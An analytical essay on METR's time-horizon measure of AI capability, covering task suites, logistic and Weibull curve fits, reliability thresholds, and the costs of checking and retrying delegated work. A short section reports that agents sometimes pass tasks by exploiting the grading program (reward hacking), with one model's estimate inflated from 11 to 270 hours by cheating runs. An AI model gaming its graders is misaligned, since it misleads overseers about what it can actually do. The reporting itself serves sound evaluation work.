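# From benchmark time horizons to real-world work: success thresholds, messy tasks and transfer between domains

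## What a time horizon measures and why people extrapolate it

The time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced it in March 2025 and updates it as new models appear. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time, where task length is the time a skilled person would need. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. By February 2026 the leading model's horizon was around 12 hours, and according to press accounts of METR's November 2026 update, the longest horizon had reached about a working week.

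People outside AI research also follow these figures. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law, the observation about computer chips that the industry planned around for half a century, and describes Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the boom is tapering off or speeding up. The tasks behind the chart are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can grade. Most paid work is quite different, so it isn't obvious what a horizon of a week or a month would imply for job automation.

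### How METR arrives at a horizon

Researchers measure a time horizon using tasks of very different lengths. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), uses 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The other 66 are single steps of one to 30 seconds, which METR wrote to measure older and weaker models.

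One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A task of just under an hour is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that applies them. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor.

METR then pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. They have about five years of experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. Kwa and colleagues collected over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average taken on a logarithmic scale so that one very slow worker does not dominate it. On the two collections of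 longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so nearly half were left out of the averages. The researchers had no human timings for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

METR then runs AI agents on the tasks. An agent is a model combined with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its step-by-step interaction with a computer. The agent attempts each task about eight times in the original paper and six times under the procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its current estimates. METR scores every run as a pass or a fail. If a task produces a score on a sliding scale, METR sets the pass threshold at human performance. On RE-Bench, for instance, an agent passes if it matches the average score that people reach in seven to nine hours.

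The last step is to fit a curve. For each agent, METR fits a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the length of the task in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the probability of success is one half whatever the slope. Each time the task doubles in length, the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by β. Kwa and colleagues don't specify the base of the logarithm in their version, and choosing base 2 changes only the units of β.

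Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6, meaning that its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. The paper's results imply roughly this slope, since its 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons. A one-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, or a probability of 77%. The probability is 35% for an eight-hour task and 23% for a 16-hour task, which takes a person two full working days. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so the agent still fails nearly a quarter of one-hour tasks, which the four-hour figure alone doesn't show.

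The method borrows from item response theory, a standard technique in psychometrics (the study of human testing) that infers a question's difficulty from who gets it right. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. This only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and on average they are. A straight line relating models' average success rate to the logarithm of human time accounts for 83% of the variation in that rate (R² = 0.83). Individual tasks scatter a good deal around the line, so two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ widely in how hard they are for a model. This affects how much to trust any one model's time horizon.

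### What the number is not

The hours in a two-hour horizon describe a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write the code in one go and need to look fewer things up.

METR wants the parts of a long task to depend on each other, as when someone debugs a complicated system and each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Stringing short tasks together therefore can't produce a long horizon. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

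A 50% success rate at a given task length can combine tasks the agent always solves, tasks it always fails, and tasks it solves only some of the time. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Since some of the unreliability is tied to particular tasks, a user could learn which ones not to delegate. It also means that retrying a failed task would often not help.

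A time horizon does not measure the share of jobs AI can do. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, even though eight hours is a working day. The human completion times it uses are closest to those of a newcomer to a project. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are much less messy than most paid work.

### The record up to the ceiling

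In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description had confused people or because agents could cheat on the task. The table gives the new suite's estimates for selected models. It also includes a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) took from METR's page.

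| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
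| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

Every row except the last predates 3 March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, which is small compared with the intervals.

METR summarises the growth as the time the frontier horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues originally found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. With the new suite, it is 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of starting year therefore matters a great deal, because a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows less than fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

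The trend also depends partly on which tasks METR happened to have. Moving to the new suite raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55% and cut the original GPT-4's by 35%, and these shifts alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the shifts to the added tasks, which probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It regards the new suite as better overall, and that may well be right.

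The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because METR was running out of hard tasks. Locating the 50% point of a curve requires some tasks that the agent mostly passes and some that it mostly fails. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) noted that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and that frontier models could already complete many of them. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the others.

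Then Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could set an upper limit on its time horizon. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that the estimate, which he remembered as 14 and a half hours, might have been eight or 20 if the suite had contained one more or one fewer task. His colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts at roughly 16 hours. METR also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

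Longer tasks would fix this, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee puts the cost of timing one person on one 160-hour task at $8,000 or more. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would take on such a task, since some would have to leave their jobs to do it.

### How cheating moves an estimate

Near a benchmark's ceiling, scoring decisions can affect the result more than the model's behavior does. Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting the program that grades it, which is called reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs, has several people review the suspicious ones, and rescores them where needed.

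METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it assessed in June 2026, was about 11 hours when runs in which the model cheated counted as failures and over 270 hours when they counted as successes.

With the slope held at 0.6, the formula predicts success on 42% of 16-hour tasks for a horizon of 11 hours and 92% for a horizon of 270 hours. (In a real fit the slope would shift as well.) The suite contains 16-hour tasks, but its longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours describes work about nine times longer than anything METR had tested. The curve gives a figure that high when an agent fails almost none of the tasks. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and it would be a mistake to treat either one as the model's true horizon.

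### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. MIT Technology Review reported the same day that METR had added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and had found models weaker on tasks that called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises that report.

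*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites another outlet, The Information, for its headline claims that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are two steps removed from METR's own tables, and the rounded figures leave out any interval METR gave.

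A doubling time of three to four and a half months is consistent with most of what METR has reported for models since 2024. It also fits the increase from 12 hours in February 2026 to about 40 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra. That is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. This comparison is weak evidence, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks and the February figure could be anywhere from five to 66 hours.

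### From the trend to a forecast

People extrapolate horizons because the trend has been unusually regular. On a logarithmic scale the frontier models since 2019 fall close to a straight line, and Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted them much better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve. They also argue that the trend is more secure than any single point on it. If a suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, and the errors largely cancel when one compares models with each other. (The move to Time Horizon 1.1 suggests the cancelling is incomplete, since it shifted old and new models in opposite directions.)

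Extrapolation also appeals to people because, under exponential growth, even a large error in the measured horizon shifts forecast dates relatively little. Suppose horizons on real work are ten times shorter than on METR's suite. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so it delays each milestone by 23 months if horizons double every seven months, and by only 12 months if they double every 3.6. This is why Kwa and colleagues could allow for a tenfold error and still predict that, in under a decade, agents will independently complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. This reasoning assumes that the error stays the same size, and the delay grows if the gap between the suite and real work widens as tasks get longer.

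Some readers extrapolate the trend to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and treats this as suggesting a median of three years to AGI. It still expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of computing budgets. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff revisits predictions she made in January 2026 about that year and finds, a month later, that those on software engineering already look much too conservative.

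The time horizon matters economically because, if the trend holds and carries over to real work, AI systems will do month-long pieces of that work within a few years. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, and their simple extrapolation in 2025 reached it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon of a 40-hour week is only about two doublings short of a month. The disagreement is over whether the trend carries over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI to argue that the tasks AI can accomplish at those companies are far shorter than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is growing.

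Even if the trend continues, the inference holds only if several other conditions are met. Users have to be able to tolerate the success rate at which the horizon is measured, and a 50% failure rate is high for most paid work. Performance has to hold up on tasks messier than METR's, and when judged by people who need to use the result, whereas METR mostly relies on a program to check it. The human completion times used to measure the horizon have to resemble those of the workers whose jobs are in question, who usually know the project far better than a contractor seeing it for the first time. Progress on software tasks has to carry over to other occupations. Finished tasks also have to lead to more output in organisations where other people still decide what to do next and check, combine and act on the results.

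## Demanding more than 50% success: how far the horizon shrinks

A user who needs an agent to succeed nine times in ten has to give it tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. METR's logistic curve gives an estimate of how much shorter, but the estimate depends on the curve's slope, which METR's data don't determine very well.

### Reading a horizon at any success rate

On METR's curve, the log-odds of success on a task of length t are β(log2 h_50 − log2 t), where h_50 is the 50% horizon. To find the task length h_q at which the agent succeeds with probability q, set the log-odds to ln(q/(1−q)) and solve for t:

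h_q = h_50 × 2^(−ln(q/(1−q))/β)

The exponent is the number of times the task length has to halve. The log-odds are 0 at 50% success and ln 4, or 1.39, at 80%, and each halving adds β to them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average slope β on the original suite at roughly 0.6, so reaching 80% takes about 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 halvings.

| Success rate | Halvings below the 50% horizon | Shrinkage | What remains of a 12-hour horizon |
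|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 | 5 times | 2 h 25 min |
| 90% | 3.7 | 13 times | 57 min |
| 95% | 4.9 | 30 times | 24 min |
| 99% | 7.7 | 200 times | 3.6 min |

Raising the required success rate from 95% to 99% shortens the horizon by a larger factor than raising it from 50% to 80%. At high success rates, each tenfold cut in the failure rate shortens the horizon about 14-fold.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, did a similar calculation in 2025, when the best model's 50% horizon was about an hour. The horizon fell to around 15 minutes for 80% success and, by what Epoch called a naive extrapolation, to less than a minute for 99%. Epoch thought reliability was one of three main reasons why people still write their own emails, even though most take less than an hour.

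### Constant and declining hazard rates

The logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. In survival analysis, this is called a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given none so far. One rationale Ord gives is that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt.

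A constant hazard makes success decay like a radioactive isotope, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h_50)

In Ord's model, the success rate is 50% for tasks as long as the 50% horizon (h_50), 25% for tasks twice as long and 6% for tasks four times as long. The logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 23% at four times the horizon, but Ord's model is more optimistic for short tasks. In his model, the horizon for a success rate q is h_q = h_50 × log2(1/q), so it is about 3 times shorter than h_50 at 80% success, 7 times at 90%, 14 times at 95% and 69 times at 99%.

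Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption that the hazard stays constant. He refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, the standard next step up in survival analysis, which adds a shape parameter k:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h_50)^k)

When k equals 1, this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and about 0.37 for METR's human testers. Newer models had much lower hazards overall, but k was not clearly related to a model's capability.

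This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. Compared with a constant hazard, a declining one predicts more success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and less on shorter ones. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 7 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is nearly 1,200 times shorter.

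The data don't settle which curve to use. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. The curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, then diverge. By Ord's reading of the fits, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one. (Hamilton's post gives gaps of tenfold and a hundredfold but attaches both to 99.9% success; the tenfold gap is presumably meant for 99%.) Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

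### What repeated runs can identify

We can't infer how the risk of failure changes during a task from how average success falls with task length, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its hazard, or risk of failing at each moment, is constant within every task. Its average success is 74% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. The average falls quickly at first because success on the hard tasks is almost zero by one hour, then slowly because the remaining successes are nearly all on easy tasks. Someone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the agent's hazard falls as it works.

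Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a version of this old point from demography for horizon curves. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is at METR's average slope, a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks could each have produced the same logistic curve. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them. Hamilton's k below 1 therefore doesn't show that the hazard falls within tasks.

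Running the same task more than once does help show whether the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, the chance of succeeding on both of two runs of a one-hour task should equal the chance of succeeding once on a two-hour task, because the total hazard is the same. If the hazard falls within a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is safer than the first, so succeeding on both one-hour runs is less likely, and the single task with the same chance of success is more than two hours long. If the hazard rises, that single task is less than two hours long. In Zhao's model, it is 1/k doublings longer than the repeated task, where k now describes the hazard within a task.

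Zhao applied this to METR's public records, which contain 41,629 runs on the older suite and 24,008 on Time Horizon 1.1, with some overlap. No model's 95% interval for the gap lay wholly above one doubling in any of the main analyses, so they gave no evidence of declining hazards. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the intervals for the five strongest models on the older suite lay wholly below one doubling. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate was 0.43, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.79. These results suggest that the hazard rises within a task, as it would if errors compound.

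The newer data are less clear. Only five of the ten strongest models had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those five had intervals below one. When Zhao kept only the tasks with human timings, none of the ten models had an interval below one.

The result also depends on assumptions that we can't check with METR's data. One is that an hour-long task behaves like the first hour of a longer task. If it doesn't, the same pattern could mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need. Zhao's paper is also a new, single-author preprint, and he discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. I am more confident in his claim that horizon curves alone can't show a declining hazard than in his evidence for a rising one.

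Other work supports the observation that an agent's runs on the same task tend to agree. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, whereas independent runs following METR's curve would have agreed only about 60% of the time. Zhao also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which found that requiring success in four runs out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4, compared with about seven for independent runs at a slope of 0.6.

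### Measured 80% horizons

METR's tasks do cover the 80% point, so we can compare the formula with estimates there. At first, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon seemed to shrink alarmingly fast. On the older suite, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, but its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. The ratio between the two is nearly 11, while the average slope predicts 5. This implies a slope of about 0.4, which would make the 99% horizon about 2,600 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about seven seconds.

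Ord had expected the Weibull fit to give this model a low, human-like k, which would have explained the discrepancy, and was puzzled when it didn't. The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 probably explains part of the discrepancy. According to METR's (2026) note on its modelling choices, the fitting procedure had penalised steep slopes. This made every curve too shallow, so 80% horizons generally came out too low.

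The table compares this pair with others. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that METR reported in March 2026. The 42 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the newer suite comes from a METR researcher's comment on LessWrong, and the 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is derived from METR's note. The last row is from *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which doesn't name the model. The model's release in April 2026 and its place at the top of METR's series fit Claude Mythos Preview.

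| Model | Suite and fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied slope | Implied 99% shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | older, corrected | 55 min | 20 min | 2.8 | 0.95 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | older, uncorrected | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.41 | 2,600 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | newer, uncorrected | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 | 0.47 | 840 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | newer, corrected | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 0.41 | 2,300 times |
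| Claude Mythos Preview | newer, corrected | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 5.6 | 0.56 | 300 times |

The second and third rows both describe Claude Opus 4.5, yet its ratio falls from 10.7 to 7.6. Zhao's fit to the newer data has no such penalty and gives a ratio of 5.6. So the gap that puzzled Ord seems to depend a good deal on METR's choice of tasks and its fitting method.

Correcting the penalty didn't stabilize the slopes. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Each of those failures counts heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve flattens, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. To show the size of the effect, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon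 almost doubled to over two hours.

Fitting other reasonable curves raises recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. Noise in the human timings probably biases these horizons down by about another 20%, though METR can't rule out anything from zero to 50%.

The definition of 80% success is also open to dispute. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) notes that it can mean an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. Random tasks include some very hard ones, which lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and about five minutes on random ones. METR's estimate was 42 minutes.

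A user who can't tell in advance which tasks are hard should want the figure for random tasks. METR's statisticians agree, but say their ordinary curve already comes close to it because they fit it to easy and hard tasks together. One of them, using a separate model, got 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspects Moss's horizons are so low because Moss's method treats errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. That seems a fair objection to the five-minute figure, but the remaining estimates still vary widely for a threshold the suite was supposed to cover.

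Nguyen and Fithian raise a problem for the formula itself. They let difficulty vary freely with human time and found it almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks across that range are about equally hard for AI. Many 80% horizons fall there. A small improvement in success can move an 80% horizon from a few minutes to half an hour, so such a jump means less than it appears to. Splitting up work may also improve reliability less than the formula predicts. If an agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, the formula with a slope of 0.6 predicts 96% success on tasks of just under four minutes, but on Nguyen and Fithian's curve the gain would be much smaller.

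### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR explains that measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. It adds that the result would be very sensitive to methodological choices and broken tasks. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of passing 100 independent trials, while one faulty task in a hundred would account for every failure that a 99% threshold allows. For failure rates nearer 0.01%, Hamilton estimates that telling the Weibull and logistic curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, compared with the 228 in METR's suite.

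An agent may not have a 99% horizon at all. The formula assumes that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. If an agent fails 2% of even the most trivial tasks, no task is short enough for it to reach 99%. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5%, a figure loosely based on how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks. Under that cap, a 99% horizon still exists but a 99.9% horizon doesn't.

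METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. That is fair over the longer record, but early in 2026 commenters under *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the 50% horizon after o3, OpenAI's April 2025 model. One suggested that measurement noise was inflating the recent 50% figures, and another said that some METR staff thought so too.

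The pairs in the table show the same lag. In the roughly 14 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew 19-fold, doubling about every three months, and the 80% horizon grew about ninefold, doubling about every four. The comparison spans two task suites, and its last 50% figure is above the 16 hours that METR considers reliable, so I wouldn't put much weight on the slower growth at 80%.

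The log-odds of 99% success are 3.3 times those of 80%, so a change in the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, measured in doublings, means a change 3.3 times as large in the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons. Taken literally, the same two pairs imply that the 99% horizon rose only from about two minutes to three and a half over those 14 months.

There is decent evidence against taking the differences between models' slopes literally. METR found that giving every model the same slope predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than fitting a slope to each model. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures. Under the shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about 5.2 times its 80% horizon, which corresponds to a slope of 0.58. Much of the variation between models is therefore probably noise, and 0.6 is a better default than the latest model's own slope. A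 shared slope makes horizons at every success rate grow in parallel, as METR expects, but only by assumption. The test also mostly covers task lengths where agents fail far more than 1% of the time.

### Turning a threshold into a delay

Like a constant error in the horizon, a stricter success rate delays each milestone by a fixed time, provided the slope stays constant:

delay = (ln(q/(1−q))/β) × doubling time

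The table uses a slope of 0.6 and the three doubling times that METR reported with Time Horizon 1.1. *The Customer Is the Builder*, which includes models up to April 2026, finds a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023, almost the same as METR's 131.

| Success rate | Doubling every 196 days (since 2019) | Every 131 days (since 2023) | Every 89 days (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 months | 10 months | 7 months |
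| 90% | 24 months | 16 months | 11 months |
| 95% | 32 months | 21 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 49 months | 33 months | 22 months |

On these trends, a 200-fold shrinkage in the horizon means a delay of two to four years, so it is not a decisive objection to forecasts of automation. If the right slope is 0.4, the middle column becomes 15 months at 80% and 49 months at 99%. The delay also depends heavily on which of Moss's two definitions of 80% success one uses. With exponential growth, his model reaches a one-month horizon five months later at 80% than at 50% if the tasks are of average difficulty, and 25 months later if they are random.

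The delay is no longer fixed if the slope changes from one generation of models to the next. If the 50% horizon quadruples while the slope falls from 0.6 to 0.45, the 80% horizon grows only about 2.3-fold and the 99% horizon shrinks by about a third. Zhao's fitted curves for successive Claude models show a similar pattern. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, from 294 to 664 minutes, while the slope fell from 0.56 to 0.42. The 80% horizon rose by about 30%, and the implied 99% horizon fell from 57 seconds to 20.

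The newer model probably didn't become less dependable on tasks of under a minute, and the shared-slope result supports that view. But if slopes did keep falling, the 50% trend would predict less and less about work that needs 99% success. If they rose, reliable automation would come sooner than the table suggests. Telling those cases apart would take thousands of runs on short tasks, and METR says it can't yet make that measurement accurately.

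## What success rate paid work needs: checking, retrying and the cost of failure

Nobody can measure a 99% horizon, but that matters only for some work. Giving a task to an agent that usually fails can save money if someone can cheaply spot the failures and do the task instead. Other tasks lose money even at a 95% success rate. The required success rate depends on what a person would charge for the task, what an attempt and a check cost, and how much damage an unnoticed failure does.

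### The break-even rule

Suppose a person does a task at cost H, an agent's attempt costs A, and checking the result costs C. The attempt succeeds with probability p. When it fails, the checker notices and a person does the whole task at the usual cost. Delegating then costs, on average,

A + C + (1 − p)H

which is less than H when

p > (A + C) / H

If a person would do a task for $200, an agent's attempt costs $10 and checking it costs $50, the break-even success rate is 60/200 = 30%. An agent with a 50% success rate lowers the average cost to $160. On METR's curve with the average slope of 0.6, an agent succeeds 30% of the time on tasks about 2.7 times as long as its 50% horizon, so in this example the 50% horizon understates the length of tasks worth delegating.

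The example is close to a real case. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much time AI models could save professionals in 44 occupations. An expert reviews each draft from a model and does the task unaided if none is good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reworks the figures for GPT-5. The expert needs 404 minutes for the average task and 109 minutes to review a draft, which the model produces in about 4.5 minutes. The break-even success rate is therefore 113.5/404, or 28%.

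Experts preferred GPT-5's draft to a human expert's 39% of the time. If only those drafts are usable, delegating to GPT-5 makes the work 1.12 times faster. A model whose drafts were always good would make it only 3.6 times faster, because someone would still have to review each one. GPT-5's true speedup is probably above 1.12, since a draft can be good enough without beating an expert's, and some failed drafts need only small fixes.

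### Failures that get past the checker

Now suppose that a share s of failures slips through, and that each one costs L to put right later. The break-even rate becomes

p > 1 − (H − A − C) / ((1 − s)H + sL)

The numerator is what a successful attempt saves, $140 in the example. The denominator is the average cost of a failure. If the checker misses 20% of failures and each of those costs $2,000, the average rises from $200 to 0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $560. The highest acceptable failure rate is then 140/560 = 25%, so the agent has to succeed at least 75% of the time. By METR's curve, that limits it to tasks about 3.6 times shorter than its 50% horizon, and nearly ten times shorter than the limit when the checker caught every failure.

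| Cost of an unnoticed failure | Required success if 5% of failures slip through | If 20% slip through |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 30% | 30% |
| $2,000 | 52% | 75% |
| $20,000 | 88% | 96.6% |
| $200,000 | 98.6% | 99.7% |

People also make mistakes, which lowers the success rate AI needs. If 5% of human results contain an unnoticed $2,000 error, the human option costs $300 on average, and the required success rate in the table falls from 75% to 62.5%.

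People who trust a tool too much can miss a large share of its errors. Lijo recalculates the results of an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the tool saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to undo.

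Lijo also tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on short financial briefs. When he told it that 3% of drafts contained an error, although 30% did, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When he told it the true rate, none got through. This is one small experiment by an independent researcher on a single model, and it doesn't show how people would behave, but it does show that a review step can miss most errors.

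Once the success rate is high enough, a check costs more than the damage it prevents. In the $2,000 example, with a $50 check, this happens at about 96.5%. But an employer has to establish that the success rate is that high before it stops checking. Lijo notes that to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below some limit, the number of audited results needed is roughly three divided by that limit, with no failures among them. For a limit of 3.5%, that is about 85 results on the same kind of task.

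### Why retries help less than they seem to

If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, five tries would produce at least one success 97% of the time. Agents' attempts aren't independent, however. Given the split that METR found near GPT-5's horizon, with a third of tasks always succeeding, a third always failing and a third varying, unlimited retries with perfect checking reach only about 67%. (The real ceiling may be a little higher, because a task with a 10% chance of success still fails six times in a row about half the time.)

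Most of the gain also comes early. If the varying tasks each succeed half the time, the first attempt succeeds on 50% of all tasks. Two-thirds of the failures are then tasks the agent can't do at all, so a second attempt at a failed task works only about 17% of the time. In the $200 example, another attempt and check costs $60, so it needs a 30% chance of success to be worth paying for. The user should therefore try once and then hand the task to a person. If attempts were independent, each retry would still have a 50% chance of success, and it would make sense to keep trying.

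*GDPval*'s more optimistic estimate for GPT-5, a 1.39-times speedup with repeated tries, matches a calculation that gives every draft the same 39% chance of success, however many have already failed. If the model can't do some tasks at all, the speedup estimate is too high.

Retries are riskier still when checking is imperfect. On a task the agent can never do, each try gives the checker another wrong result that it might accept. If the chance of that is 20% per try, there is a 67% chance that the checker will accept a wrong result within five tries.

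### Measuring consistency: pass@k and pass^k

Researchers summarise repeated runs of the same task with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If the runs were independent, each with success probability p, these would equal 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. Pass@k suits a user who can recognise a good result and discard the rest, while pass^k suits one who runs the same process every day and acts on every result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a pass^k far below pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance.

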